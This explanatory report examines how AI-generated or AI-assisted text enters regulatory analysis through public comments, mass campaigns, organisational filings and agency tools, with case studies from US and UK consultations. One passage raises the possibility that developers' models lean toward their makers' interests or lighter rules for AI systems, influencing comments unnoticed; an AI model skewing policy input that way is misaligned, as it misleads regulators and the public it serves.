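# How AI-written and AI-influenced material reaches human regulatory analysts

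## What human-only analysis is, and where AI material can enter it

Regulatory analysis is the work a government body does before it makes or changes a rule. Its staff identify the problem, collect evidence, hear from the people the rule would affect, compare options and write down the reasons for the choice. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do some version of nearly all of these tasks. Some people think they should not, especially when the rule is about AI. Human-only analysis is regulatory analysis in which people do the reading, reasoning and drafting without AI tools.

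The definition covers only the analyst's own work. The analyst also reads public comments, company submissions, research papers, consultants' reports and search results, and the people who produce those may use any tools they like. AI-shaped input (any source whose text, evidence or choice of points an AI system produced or materially influenced) can therefore reach an analyst who has never used a chatbot.

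### How a rule gets made

An analyst usually begins with scoping, which means working out what the problem is, how big it is, and what the law lets the agency do about it. The analyst then gathers evidence from journals, industry data, earlier rules and a lot of ordinary web searching. Next, the analyst draws up options, normally including doing nothing, estimates what each would cost and achieve, and later revises the analysis in response to public comments. Finally, someone writes up the reasons for the decision. Outside text can enter at every stage. It probably has the most effect early on, since an option that nobody listed during scoping is unlikely to get a cost estimate later.

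In the United States, the default way to make a regulation is notice-and-comment rulemaking, under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from anyone, and must answer the significant ones before the rule is final. A public file called the docket holds the proposal, the comments and the final rule. The lawyer Jordan Ascher explains in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (2026) that a proposal can draw hundreds of thousands or even millions of comments, and that final rules can run to hundreds of pages. Agencies write at this length partly to protect their rules against lawsuits. A court can set a rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious" if, for example, the agency overlooked an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted the evidence it had.

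A UK government department consults by publishing its proposals with a set of questions, and later publishes a response to the answers. A UK parliamentary inquiry starts with a committee's call for written evidence and usually leads to hearings and a report, to which the government replies.

Comments seem to change rules. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) traces 42.3 million comments, sent to 44 US agencies between 2016 and 2026, into the final texts. When a comment could be matched to a provision that the agency later modified, the final rule directly took up the comment's wording 10.8% of the time. For provisions that first appeared in the final rule, the figure was 26%. A language model assigned these labels, and human reviewers upheld 80% of the "direct uptake" ones in a small blind check. Matching wording also does not prove that the comment caused the change. But even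 half those rates would mean that sentences from comments regularly end up in the law, and any that a model wrote would get there without an official using an AI tool.

### Three things "human-only" can mean

A promise of human-only analysis could mean that no AI drafts the agency's documents. It could also mean that no AI helps staff read and search, so a person goes through the comments and no chatbot summarises the literature. Or it could mean that the sources themselves are free of AI material.

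A manager can forbid staff to use AI for drafting. The agency owns the computers and employs the people, so it can block the tools, ask for version histories and discipline anyone who cheats. A manager can also forbid staff to use AI for reading and searching, but this is harder to enforce because search engines now put model-written answers above their links, and staff may not think of a search page as an AI tool. Together, these two bans amount to human-only analysis as defined above.

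Managers cannot keep AI out of the sources analysts read, because commenters do not work for the agency and the agency often cannot tell how they wrote their comments. It also cannot safely ignore comments it suspects were written with AI. Marcum and Paine, who both used to read and answer comments in federal posts, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that the Administrative Procedure Act directs attention to the substance of the distinct arguments in a docket. An objection can be sound even if a model phrased it, and an agency that discarded a sound objection because of its phrasing would probably risk a lawsuit.

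Even committed opponents of AI in government stop short of asking for AI-free sources. Skerry (2026), in *Don’t Believe the Hype*, sets out the position of the advocacy group Public Citizen, which holds that the federal government should not deploy AI in rulemaking at all. The same memo says that the group does not want to stop individuals from using AI to write or edit their comments. (It does want agencies to be able to identify fraudulent comments that bots submit.)

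Disclosure can do slightly more than a ban. Ascher's *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking* describes a comment that his organisation, Governing for Impact, filed on a proposed personnel rule. The organisation asked the agency which AI product it had used, with what prompts, how staff had checked the output, and whether people outside the agency had used AI as part of the rulemaking. An agency could answer the last question for its contractors, but it is hard to see how it could do so for several thousand public commenters.

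### Degrees of influence

"Written with AI" covers everything from a spelling check to a forged letter. A rough scale helps.

| Degree | What the model did | What the named author contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Edited | Corrected grammar, tone or length | The argument, the evidence and a full draft |
| Partly drafted | Wrote some passages from the author's notes | The position and most of the points |
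| Researched with AI | Found or chose the studies, examples and objections | The prose, perhaps all of it |
| Wholly generated | Wrote everything from a short instruction | The instruction and the decision to submit |
| Generated and falsely attributed | Wrote everything, for someone else to submit under the author's name | Nothing |

The top three rows are AI-assisted text and the bottom two are AI-generated text. "Researched with AI" is below "partly drafted" because the model selects material before the author has settled what to say, and this selection leaves no trace in the style.

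The scale measures how much the model did, which is a poor guide to how much damage the text can do. If a fisherman gives a chatbot three facts about his catch and submits whatever it writes, the agency still learns those three facts. A policy director who types every word of a brief but takes all its studies from a chatbot's list may tell the agency much less. Software that looks for machine-written prose would flag the fisherman's submission rather than the director's brief.

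### Three different harms

**False volume** is the appearance of more people, or more independent views, than there really are. Legally, it should matter least. Marcum and Paine note that the APA does not require agencies to consider how many comments arrive, and that a high count can hide the few useful ones. But a large volume of comments still takes time to read and attracts news coverage. It may also sway a board that has to vote in public. Skerry cites a Southern California air-quality rule that failed after a large number of AI-generated comments. Sending text now takes little effort. According to FedScoop's *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, an adviser at the US Department of Transportation (DOT) said that the government used to get perhaps 10 replies to a request for information or proposals and now gets 500, because everyone uses a chatbot. This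 is one official's remark about procurement, and the senders may all be real companies, but the replies take just as long to read.

**False evidence** is a study that does not exist, a real study that the text misrepresents, or an invented figure. One item is enough to do harm, however many comments there are, because an agency that relies on it gives a court a reason to throw out the rule. It is also the easiest of the three harms to check for, because someone can look up the reference.

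**Tilted framing** can get past even a perfect fact-check. Framing is the choice of which considerations, options and comparisons a text presents, and a submission can be entirely true yet leave out the option its readers most needed to consider. An omission has no reference to check. An analyst who knows the field well may notice the gap, but one who is new to it may assume the submission's list of issues is complete. Only tests on analysts can establish how often they pass such framing on.

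### When the rule is about AI

When manufacturers comment on a rule about pesticide residues, staff will see who submitted the comments and read them with the manufacturers' interests in mind. The manufacturers don't also supply the software that farmers, toxicologists and environmental groups use to write their comments. A rule on AI is normally different, because a handful of developers whom it would bind also make the tools that commenters on every side use for research and drafting. If those tools are biased towards their makers' interests, or simply towards lighter rules for systems like themselves, the bias can appear in comments from the developers' opponents, where nobody is looking for it. Because many commenters use the same few models, the same bias can also appear in many comments and look like agreement.

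How large that lean is, if it exists, is a separate question. At a panel covered in GovExec's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), J.B. Branch of Public Citizen worried about officials using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which critics have accused of giving answers that match Musk's own opinions. That concern is about one product and one owner, and nobody on the panel offered a measurement. In a separate essay on the mechanics of LLMs, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), Ascher asks whether tools controlled by very powerful private companies should have any substantive part in federal policymaking, and leaves the question open.

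His essay does supply a mechanism that doesn't require bad intent. An LLM produces text that is likely given its training data, so how people have written about a policy problem may shape what the model writes about it. If companies and their lawyers wrote most of the existing text on an AI policy topic, a developer with no agenda could still release a model that reproduces the emphasis of that text.

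### The cases for and against reserving the work to people

The main argument for human-only analysis is that an agency owes the public its own reasons. Ascher's article on the DOT quotes courts insisting that responsibility for a policy decision stay with the agency "rather than the computer", though he concedes that no court has yet tested whether rubber-stamping a model's draft breaks the law. Models also make mistakes in fluent, confident prose, which encourages tired readers to defer to them. Skerry thinks that verifying an AI-built record, including what the model left out, would probably take longer than having experts build it. She gives no timings, but her point about omissions is hard to answer, because finding what is missing from a body of evidence means more or less assembling it again. For rules on AI, a further reason is that the models' developers have an interest in the outcome.

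Against this, the reading has to get done. DOT's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, says that the department receives tens of thousands of comments on its complicated rules, according to CDO Magazine. The older way of coping was hardly a panel of experts poring over each page. Cary Coglianese, who teaches regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled at the panel that GovExec covered how contractors used to photocopy comments, clip them apart and sort the clippings into categories. Ascher's *Some First Principles* makes a related point: senior officials have always delegated to fallible juniors and managed the risk by reviewing the work. (He would still keep LLMs away from any task where checking the answer costs as much as producing it, and he is unsure whether summarising a large docket passes that test.)

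Another objection is that banning analysts from using AI tools does not remove AI material from their sources, so the agency bears all the drawbacks of human-only work and may get only part of the benefit. The strength of this objection depends on how much AI material arrives and how much of it analysts filter out. If little gets through, the ban roughly achieves its purpose, but if a lot does, the ban mostly changes who writes the text, and AI still shapes much of the content.

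### What agencies are doing meanwhile

US agencies are mostly moving the other way. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) counts 3,611 uses of AI across 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. That count covers every kind of use, and rulemaking is a small part of it. Spangher and colleagues find at least seven federal agencies that report AI tools for comment analysis. The documents they cite are mostly from 2024, so the number is probably higher now.

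The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports a proposed rule, opposes it or is neutral, and the DOT uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Both examples come from an August 2026 Bloomberg report quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). Sorting by sentiment suits rulemaking poorly, because a comment's legal weight depends on its arguments. False volume would also distort a tally of supporters and opponents.

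The DOT wants to use AI for more than comments. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini and, according to one staff member, had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and that "good enough" would do. A presenter put Gemini's share of the work at 80% to 90%. But one attendee recalled that in his live demonstration, the model produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking but apparently lacked the regulatory text. Two technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it marketing.

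On 26 October 2026 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises agencies on procedure, opened a study of how agencies receive, process and answer comments. The study may lead to official guidance. The conference's notice mentions "algorithmic tools" without naming AI, according to National Law Review's *The Administrative Conference of the United States Seeks Input*.

AI material can also enter through other agencies' rules, explanations and comment summaries, which analysts treat as some of their most reliable sources. Proposals for human-only analysis tend to leave this channel out. If Gemini drafted an explanation published by an agency, an analyst who uses no AI will still be reading AI-influenced material. The public inventories might show that the agency uses such a tool, but not which pages the tool wrote.

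## Mass comment campaigns in dockets and consultations

A mass comment campaign is an organised effort to send an agency many identical or similar comments under different names. Charities, unions and trade associations have run such campaigns for decades, and they are legitimate if the people named agreed to take part. They can grow very large without sophisticated software. When the UK consulted on plain packaging for cigarettes, campaigns supplied 665,989 of the 668,433 responses, according to Central de Noticias Madariaga's *Hacen una encuesta oficial para saber qué opina la gente* (2026), an Argentine report on research into tobacco lobbying.

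### From client to docket

A campaign usually starts with a client, such as a company or an advocacy group, that wants a rule changed. The client hires a consultant, who hires a firm with a software platform and a contact list. The list might hold the group's members, people who once signed a petition, or consumers who gave their details to enter a prize draw. Everyone on it gets an email or an advert linking to a page with a suggested message, and one click sends it to the agency under the visitor's name. Some platforms let the sender edit the text, or swap phrases automatically so the letters don't all look the same. Agency staff then group the duplicates, read one copy of each, look for anything an individual sender added, and record how many arrived.

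The agency receives a name and a message but doesn't see whether the named person clicked to submit the message. If a firm skips the recruiting and fills in names from its list, the agency receives the same thing.

In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from blocking or slowing particular sites. The New York Attorney General concluded in a 2021 report that nearly 18 million of them were fake. The broadband industry had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million comments. Its contractors were meant to recruit real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes, but nearly all of the contractors made up people's consent, and one took names and addresses from a data breach. The investigators did not find that the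 broadband companies knew about this. A 19-year-old student used software and invented names to file another 7.7 million comments in favour of the rules.

Marcum and Paine attribute the volume of comments the FCC received largely to a bot farm. That description fits the student better than the contractors, who mostly worked from lists of real people. Neither side needed a language model to produce its comments.

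### What language models change

Agencies handle large numbers of comments mainly by matching text. The software typically splits each comment into overlapping runs of, say, five words. It then scores each pair of comments by dividing the number of runs they share by the number that appear in either, so two copies of the same letter score 1.

If two versions of a letter agree at each word with probability *q*, a five-word run matches with probability *q*⁵, and the score is about *q*⁵/(2 − *q*⁵). When *q* is 0.9, the score is about 0.42, far higher than two strangers' letters would score by chance, so the software can still group the letters. When *q* is 0.5, the score drops below 0.02 and the pair looks unrelated.

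Text varied with older tools is mostly detectable, because these tools swap phrases inside a fixed template. In the FCC docket, the data scientist Jeff Kao found about 1.3 million comments that software had built this way. The phrases varied but always came in the same order, which revealed the template. A language model can change the order, length, tone and the sender's supposed life story, and each extra version costs almost nothing.

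Text matching still catches campaigns that reuse the same wording. A University of Melbourne study of Australia's vaping reforms found text from a campaign led by the tobacco and vaping industry in more than a quarter of submissions from individual vapers, according to SEATCA's *quarter of submissions from vape users to australian inquiry parrot text*. If the campaign had offered to rephrase its text for each visitor, text matching would probably have found far fewer of these submissions.

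In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, tested AI-written comments in a live federal consultation on Idaho's request for a waiver to change its Medicaid programme. He trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about previous waivers and used a program to submit 1,001 generated comments through the federal website. The site accepted them, and they made up about 55% of all comments on the waiver. He also showed a mixture of real and generated comments to people recruited online, who told them apart about as accurately as they would have by chance. He then withdrew the generated comments. The people he recruited weren't Medicaid officials, who might have noticed problems with the substance. But GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, so I would treat the result as a lower bound on what a campaign can now do.

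An agency can respond by grouping comments by meaning instead of wording. This groups reworded letters together, but it also groups them with comments from people who independently have the same complaint, and analysts can't tell the two apart from the text. This hardly matters for the agency's legal duty to answer each distinct argument, since one answer covers the whole group, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to know how many people object.

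Agencies now also buy language models partly to group comments by meaning. An office that bans them would have to do this by hand or with cruder software, which is getting worse at the task as the text becomes more varied. Human-only analysis therefore takes more work, even if the campaign fools none of the analysts.

### The South Coast emails

The best-known recent case is in Southern California, though it is less clear-cut than its reputation suggests. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people, voted 7–5 against two rules on gas furnaces and water heaters. The rules would have set rising sales targets for electric alternatives, reaching 90% by 2036, and charged manufacturers a fee on each gas unit. The district's staff expected them to prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the district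 received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most agenda items draw fewer than ten comments.

The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* reports, based on public records, that the emails came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired the company. He is also a partner in a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid.

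CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If so, it got roughly one message for every 25 people, a high but plausible response rate for a list of people picked for their views.

District staff nevertheless thought the emails looked odd. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that one thanked Wayne Nastri, the district's executive officer, for opposing a rule his own agency had written. Several messages under different names came from the same CiviClick address, though that could just be how the platform delivers its mail. The district's security team wrote to 172 of the named senders to ask whether they knew about the emails. Of the five who replied, two said they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it.

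Three denials out of five replies is very little evidence, though people have quoted it as "a majority". Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unknowing senders would run from about 15% to 95%. The sample was not random, though, because people whose names had been misused had more reason to reply than people who had clicked a button to send a comment. Clevinger suggested that the three had forgotten, which is possible after so many months. The district said it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch.

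It is disputed whether AI wrote the emails. The newspaper first reported that an AI-powered platform had generated them. After publication, Clevinger said that AI had not written the letters in this campaign. He said that other clients were using the company's AI writing tool, and that parts of its software used AI for tasks such as describing campaign pages. He would not explain how the company had produced the messages, citing confidentiality. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club, an environmental group that backed the rules, told Takemura that he was highly sceptical of the denial.

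The district reviewed language patterns and metadata and judged the emails suspect, but it did not definitively conclude that AI had generated them, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Skerry's description of them as AI-generated goes further than the evidence. So does the Sierra Club press release *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, in which 22 state and local officials asked the attorney general and four district attorneys to investigate. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case in March 2026. In June the district was still working on changes to its comment process, and one option was human verification of every submission.

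Nobody can show that the emails changed the outcome of the vote, but people inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that they almost certainly influenced it. Klink said in a sponsored article that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but the article was more or less an advertisement. He also counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups on his side, and board member Janet Nguyen explained her vote by the cost to households. One changed vote would have produced a tie, so a small influence could have been enough to change the outcome.

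In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails in favour of a gas pipeline and found that the supposed senders had no idea what the commissioners were talking about. In the San Francisco Bay Area, a group called the Common Sense Coalition used another platform, Speak4, to email air-quality regulators about pollution rules. The San Francisco Chronicle found ten people who said they had never sent the messages bearing their names. One of them, Anthony Clewis, called his letter "forged". Mary Nichols, a former chair of the state's air regulator, pointed out in a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that the coalition is a project of the Bay Area Council, a business group whose members include Chevron and Phillips 66.

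Ten denials are firmer evidence than three, though the ten came from a campaign of dozens of comments rather than thousands. Speak4 advertises its use of AI, but here too the denials are about consent and don't establish who wrote the text. A comment sent in the name of someone who never saw it is equally false whether it is a form letter or a personalised message.

### The UK vaping consultation

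In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about a generational ban on tobacco sales and new limits on vapes, including disposable ones. It received 118,756 responses and discarded 90,835 (76%) as the work of automated programs. In the journal *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, Nason Maani of Edinburgh University and Anna Gilmore of Bath University described this as apparently the first documented case of large-scale automated interference in a formal consultation on public health policy. Headlines about "AI bots" soon followed, including IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses* and Bowthorpe's (2026) *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*.

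The evidence points to simple bots. Every excluded response consisted only of multiple-choice answers, according to Central de Noticias Madariaga and TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka botları İngiltere'deki elektronik sigara yasağı anketini manipüle etmeye çalıştı*, a report by Turkey's public broadcaster. All but two targeted the same question and opposed restrictions on selling disposable vapes. The same number, 90,833, claimed to have heard about the consultation on social media. A short script that repeatedly ticks the same boxes would produce this pattern, and programmers have been able to write such scripts for about as long as web forms have existed. IBTimes UK mentions "heavily duplicated wording", which is hard to reconcile with responses that contained no writing.

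Officials identified the bots by their behaviour. In a passage that does not mention AI, the government's response, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), lists three signs: the data did not fit the path a person would have followed through the form, the same responses recurred many times, and they arrived at high frequency from a small number of IP addresses (the numbers that identify internet connections).

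Officials may have noticed the bots early. The consultation page, *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping* (2023), records that on 16 October, four days after the launch, they added IP addresses to the list of personal data they collected. On closing day, *Plans progressed to create a smokefree generation*, a government press release, put the total at roughly 25,000 responses, so someone had presumably set aside most of the bot responses by then.

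After the filter removed the bot responses, 79.6% of those remaining supported restrictions on disposable vapes. With the bots included, support would have been below 19%. The researchers could not establish who ran the campaign, though they noted that tobacco companies had tried to swamp earlier consultations with recruitment drives and postcards. A health department spokesperson, quoted in Black's *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (2026), said that its controls had "worked effectively in this case".

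The checks worked, but against an opponent who made very little effort. The form also had 27 free-text boxes of up to 300 words each. The department used software to group individuals' answers by similar wording, and at least two officials then read samples and named the themes. A campaign that filled those boxes with varied, model-written answers could have put its own themes into the analysis. The checks on IP addresses and speed might still have caught it, since they don't depend on wording, but an operator can rent more addresses and submit more slowly.

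A European Union consultation on tobacco is a likelier example of generative AI use, because the accusation there concerns generated text. Generation Without Tobacco's *Philip Morris used AI to flood the European tobacco consultation* (2026) says that the company used automatically generated responses to present its own interests as citizen participation, and cites an investigation by the Dutch programme Pointer. Generation Without Tobacco campaigns against the industry, so its summary needs some caution.

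Accusations can also be wrong. After claims of suspicious responses to an EU consultation on nicotine taxes, one commentator wanted the European Commission to disregard the results. According to an opinion piece in The Critic, journalists at Clearing The Air, a website sympathetic to vaping, then analysed the responses with language models and found little repeated text and no suspicious bursts. The lack of bursts is some evidence that separate people wrote the responses. The lack of repetition used to be decent evidence of this too, but it is now weak because a competent campaign would produce varied text.

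### Counting comments

Until September 2026, anyone could inflate a comment count on Regulations.gov, the main US website for federal comments, without a bot. A commenter who attached a file could tick a box to say that the file represented more than one person, then enter any number up to 999,999. The site added that number to the docket's public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) report in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that they tested this on a Bureau of Land Management docket, and the count went from 310 to over a million by the next day.

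The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and on 10 September relabelled the total as a count of submissions, including unpublished ones. It has not corrected the old figures. Marcum and Haddad compared the numbers received and posted for a random sample of 300 proposed rules and found that most agreed closely. A few of the dockets they examined show very large gaps:

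| Docket | Received | Posted | Likely reason for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Land Management test docket | 1,037,743 | 4,477 | Marcum and Haddad's own test |
| White House budget office rule on federal grants | 496,606 | 164,654 | Inflated counter |
| Aviation safety order for one Airbus Canada model | 656,575 | 4 | Inflation suspected but unproven |
| Copyright Office rule on royalty payments | 91,510 | 0 | Inflation suspected but unproven |
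| Environmental Protection Agency rule on protected waters | 121,798 | 2,095 | Agency posts one letter to represent each campaign |

Reporters cited the half-million figure for the grants rule as a measure of public interest. The real total was still very large, but a journalist or busy official who relied on the number at the top of the page would have been wrong by a factor of three.

Very large dockets are becoming more common. Marcum and Paine counted published comments on rulemaking dockets and found an average of about 46,000 a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. Agencies did not open proportionally more dockets. The growth came from a small number of dockets that drew large, mobilised responses.

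Language models can't be the main cause, because most of this growth came before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Email lists, online petitions and angrier politics probably explain much of it. The figures are also incomplete. They leave out the FCC's 22 million comments because the FCC runs its own comment system, and they undercount campaigns at agencies that post one letter for a whole campaign. A rise in model-written comments could easily go unnoticed within this trend.

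### Who is moved by volume

Because the APA concerns arguments rather than headcounts, the appointed staff who draft federal rules have good reason to ignore the total number of comments, although Marcum and Paine think it can still roughly indicate support or opposition. The staff's political superiors read the news, however, and may take the total more seriously than the staff, who know what the comments contain.

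Members of an elected board, by contrast, represent people, so they can legitimately care how many constituents object to a rule. That makes them more vulnerable to a false count. The South Coast board, which includes both elected and appointed members, rejected in a single vote rules that its staff had spent nearly two years on. Even if all 20,000 emails were genuine, they amount to about one for every 850 residents, which is very little evidence of what the other residents wanted.

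Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, told Planning Magazine that officials used to be able to infer a lot from their mail because sending an opinion took some effort, which showed that the sender cared. If AI cuts that effort to zero, he says, a mayor or senator can no longer tell what matters to the public. I think this is right, although one-click form letters had already removed most of the effort. Officials could still discount a form letter on sight and take a personal letter as a sign of real feeling, but language models remove the difference between the two.

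Officials running UK consultations analyse the arguments, but they also publish the percentages of respondents for and against each proposal, as a poll would, even though respondents are self-selected. The bots in the vaping consultation targeted one of those percentages.

In the same consultation, the government also considered who was responding. It required all respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry. It summarised the views of the 307 who declared links but excluded those views from its decision, in line with an international treaty on tobacco control. It did not ask directly about links to the vaping industry.

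### Real people who write with AI

Many AI-assisted comments come from people with a real stake who would rather not write a formal letter. Kelly Hickler, a planning consultant interviewed by Planning Magazine, says that online comments already bring in people with caring responsibilities, disabilities or shift work who would never get to a hearing. Chatbots also bring in people who can get online but find official language hard or are writing in their second language. Their comments may be the only way the agency learns about a problem.

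There is decent evidence of this kind of use in complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit-reporting firms. Weixin Liang and colleagues, in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025), estimated that models had helped to write about 18% of the complaint text by late 2024, up from almost nothing before ChatGPT. They based the estimate on word frequencies across all the complaints, so it doesn't show which complaints were written with a model's help. The estimate is also two years old, and the share has probably risen since.

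Using a language model seems to help people who file complaints. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin ran a commercial detector over more than a million CFPB complaints from 2015 to 2024. They found a similar rise, and also that people who used a model were more likely to get some relief from the company. People who write better complaints might also be more likely to try new tools, so the researchers used statistical methods meant to separate the two. They supported the result with an experiment in which model-edited complaints were more persuasive.

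A complaint is an easier case than a comment on a rule, because the person complaining knows what the bank did and the model only has to word it well. Someone commenting on a proposed AI regulation may have a strong feeling and few facts, and the model may then supply most of the argument. But an agency that discounted everything written in a chatbot's style would lose both kinds of submission. This might affect some groups more than others, since Liang and colleagues found slightly higher chatbot use in areas where fewer people had been to college.

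## Submissions and reports that organisations draft with AI

Companies, trade associations and think tanks usually send a regulator a signed document of ten to fifty pages, with legal arguments, cost figures and footnotes. For many rules, the regulator receives only a few dozen of these. Analysts read them closely, partly because they contain technical detail the agency would struggle to get elsewhere, and partly because an organisation that goes to this much trouble may sue if the agency ignores its points.

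AI material can therefore influence a rule more here than in a mass campaign. An agency that receives 60 filings might adopt a definition or cost estimate from one of them, whereas a single comment among the 22 million on net neutrality could hardly change anything by itself. Spangher and colleagues found that final rules sometimes reuse the wording of comments, and long filings are probably the most likely to propose wording.

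Until recently, a polished fifty-page submission on an organisation's letterhead was decent evidence that somebody competent had spent weeks on the subject. Now AI might have drafted it, and a competent person might have spent only an afternoon checking the draft, or nobody might have checked it.

### Where a model enters the work

Suppose a trade association has four policy staff and follows twenty regulators. To spot new proposals, the staff can have a chatbot go through each morning's notices and summarise the relevant ones. They then decide from the summaries whether to respond and to which parts. If a summary leaves out a provision, the association may never comment on it, and the agency will not know that anything is missing.

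Next, the staff look for arguments. Someone asks a model how the rule would affect small manufacturers, gets back eight objections and keeps five. Then they draft, and may write the sections they care about themselves and give the model notes for the rest. They add references last. Careful offices gather evidence before they make the argument, but people in a hurry often want a study to support a sentence they have already written, and a chatbot will nearly always produce one.

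| Stage | What the model does | Trace in the finished document |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Summarises proposals and picks out provisions | None |
| Finding arguments | Lists objections, options and examples | Usually none |
| Drafting | Turns notes into finished sections | A style that detection software may recognise |
| Supplying references | Finds supporting works, or invents them | Works that do not exist, or links that carry a chatbot's tag |

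The first two stages determine what the submission is about and leave the least evidence. Nearly every measurement in this area is of the third or fourth stage.

There is little survey evidence about the people who draft submissions. PR Newswire's *57% of Comms Professionals Use AI to Craft Press Releases* (2025) reports a survey of nearly 1,000 communications staff. PR Newswire sells press release distribution, and writing a press release is a different job from lobbying, so the 57% is only a rough guide to AI use in policy teams. The same survey found that 91% of respondents reuse their press release material elsewhere, so text that a model drafted for a press release may well reappear in a submission.

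AI developers' regulatory filings would be especially interesting, since these companies have the best tools and, when a rule is about AI, the most at stake. But developers, like other organisations, don't normally disclose how they wrote a filing.

Some think tanks are more open about their use of AI. The Technology Policy Institute, which studies telecoms and technology regulation in Washington, has published posts such as "What I Learned Running a Hundred-Page Empirical Study With AI". It also produced one of the few direct measurements of AI text in regulatory filings.

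### The FCC filings

Nathaniel Lovin of the institute downloaded the comments from two FCC proceedings and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. One proceeding, on the move from old telephone networks to internet-based ones, had 61 comments, and the other, on satellite licensing, had 83. Most of the comments came from companies, trade groups and advocacy organisations, so they are a fair test of whether organisations draft submissions with AI.

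Pangram splits a document into overlapping stretches of text, called windows, and scores each from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). It also labels the document as a whole. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, Pangram rated 131 of the 144 comments fully human and two fully AI-generated, one in each proceeding. The other 11 showed some AI signal, mostly faint. Pangram flagged 45 of 972 windows in the telephone proceeding and 11 of 919 in the satellite proceeding, or about 3% overall.

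One of those 11 came from Embratel TVSAT, a Brazilian satellite operator, and scored 0.35 overall. The scores for its 17 windows follow in reading order.

| Part of the Embratel filing | Windows | AI score |
|---|---|---|
| Contents, summary, foreign ownership, milestones, surety bonds | 7 | 0–4% |
| Terms for the change to new bonds | 1 | 26% |
| Satellite spacing, end-of-life disposal, US contact person | 3 | 54–67% |
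| Default service rules | 1 | 25% |
| Coordination between operators, exemptions for existing licences | 2 | 56–59% |
| Reporting of orbital data | 1 | 42% |
| Numbered proposals on orbital data | 1 | 79% |
| Final considerations | 1 | 53% |

The institute interprets the scores to mean that lawyers wrote the parts that needed their knowledge and a model then drafted the more formulaic sections. This is plausible, and many firms will probably work this way. But the scores could have other explanations. Two people might have written the two halves, with only one of them using a model. The second half might have gone through a translation tool. Routine regulatory prose might also look more like a model's output, though then more of the other 143 filings would probably have set off the detector.

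The AI-assisted half still matters. A list of five specific proposals for changing a reporting rule received the highest score in the filing. An official looking for text to adopt would turn to a list like that first, and might skip the company background.

According to a note at the top of the post reporting these results, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all of it, from prompts by the institute's president, Scott Wallsten. An FCC official who cited the post as evidence that few filings contain AI text would therefore be relying on AI-written material. The counts are fairly easy to trust, since anyone can repeat the analysis, but the text describes one result incorrectly. It lists the section on orbital data reporting among those that consistently scored above 50%, while the chart beneath gives that section 42%. The error changes nothing important, but it makes the pattern look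 cleaner than the one Pangram found.

The study is also small, covering two proceedings on subjects that few members of the public follow. The FCC opened both in 2025, so the figures may already be out of date. The study relies on one detector, which can miss AI-written text that a person has edited and would not detect arguments that filers took from a chatbot and put in their own words.

### AI text in press releases, opinion pieces and web pages

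Corporate press releases look very different. Liang and colleagues, whose estimate for consumer complaints appeared above, applied the same word-frequency method to 537,413 of them. By late 2024, they put the model-assisted share of the text at up to 24%. For press releases from the United Nations the figure was about 14%. Scimex's *Nearly a quarter of corporate press releases are probably written by AI* reproduces a news release on the study, which says that use across the different kinds of document rose from 1.5% to 15% in the nine months after ChatGPT appeared. It adds that the method struggles with text that people have heavily edited, so the true figures may be higher. (The headline is slightly off, because a quarter of the text isn't the same as a quarter of the releases. Many companies may each have used a model for a few sentences.)

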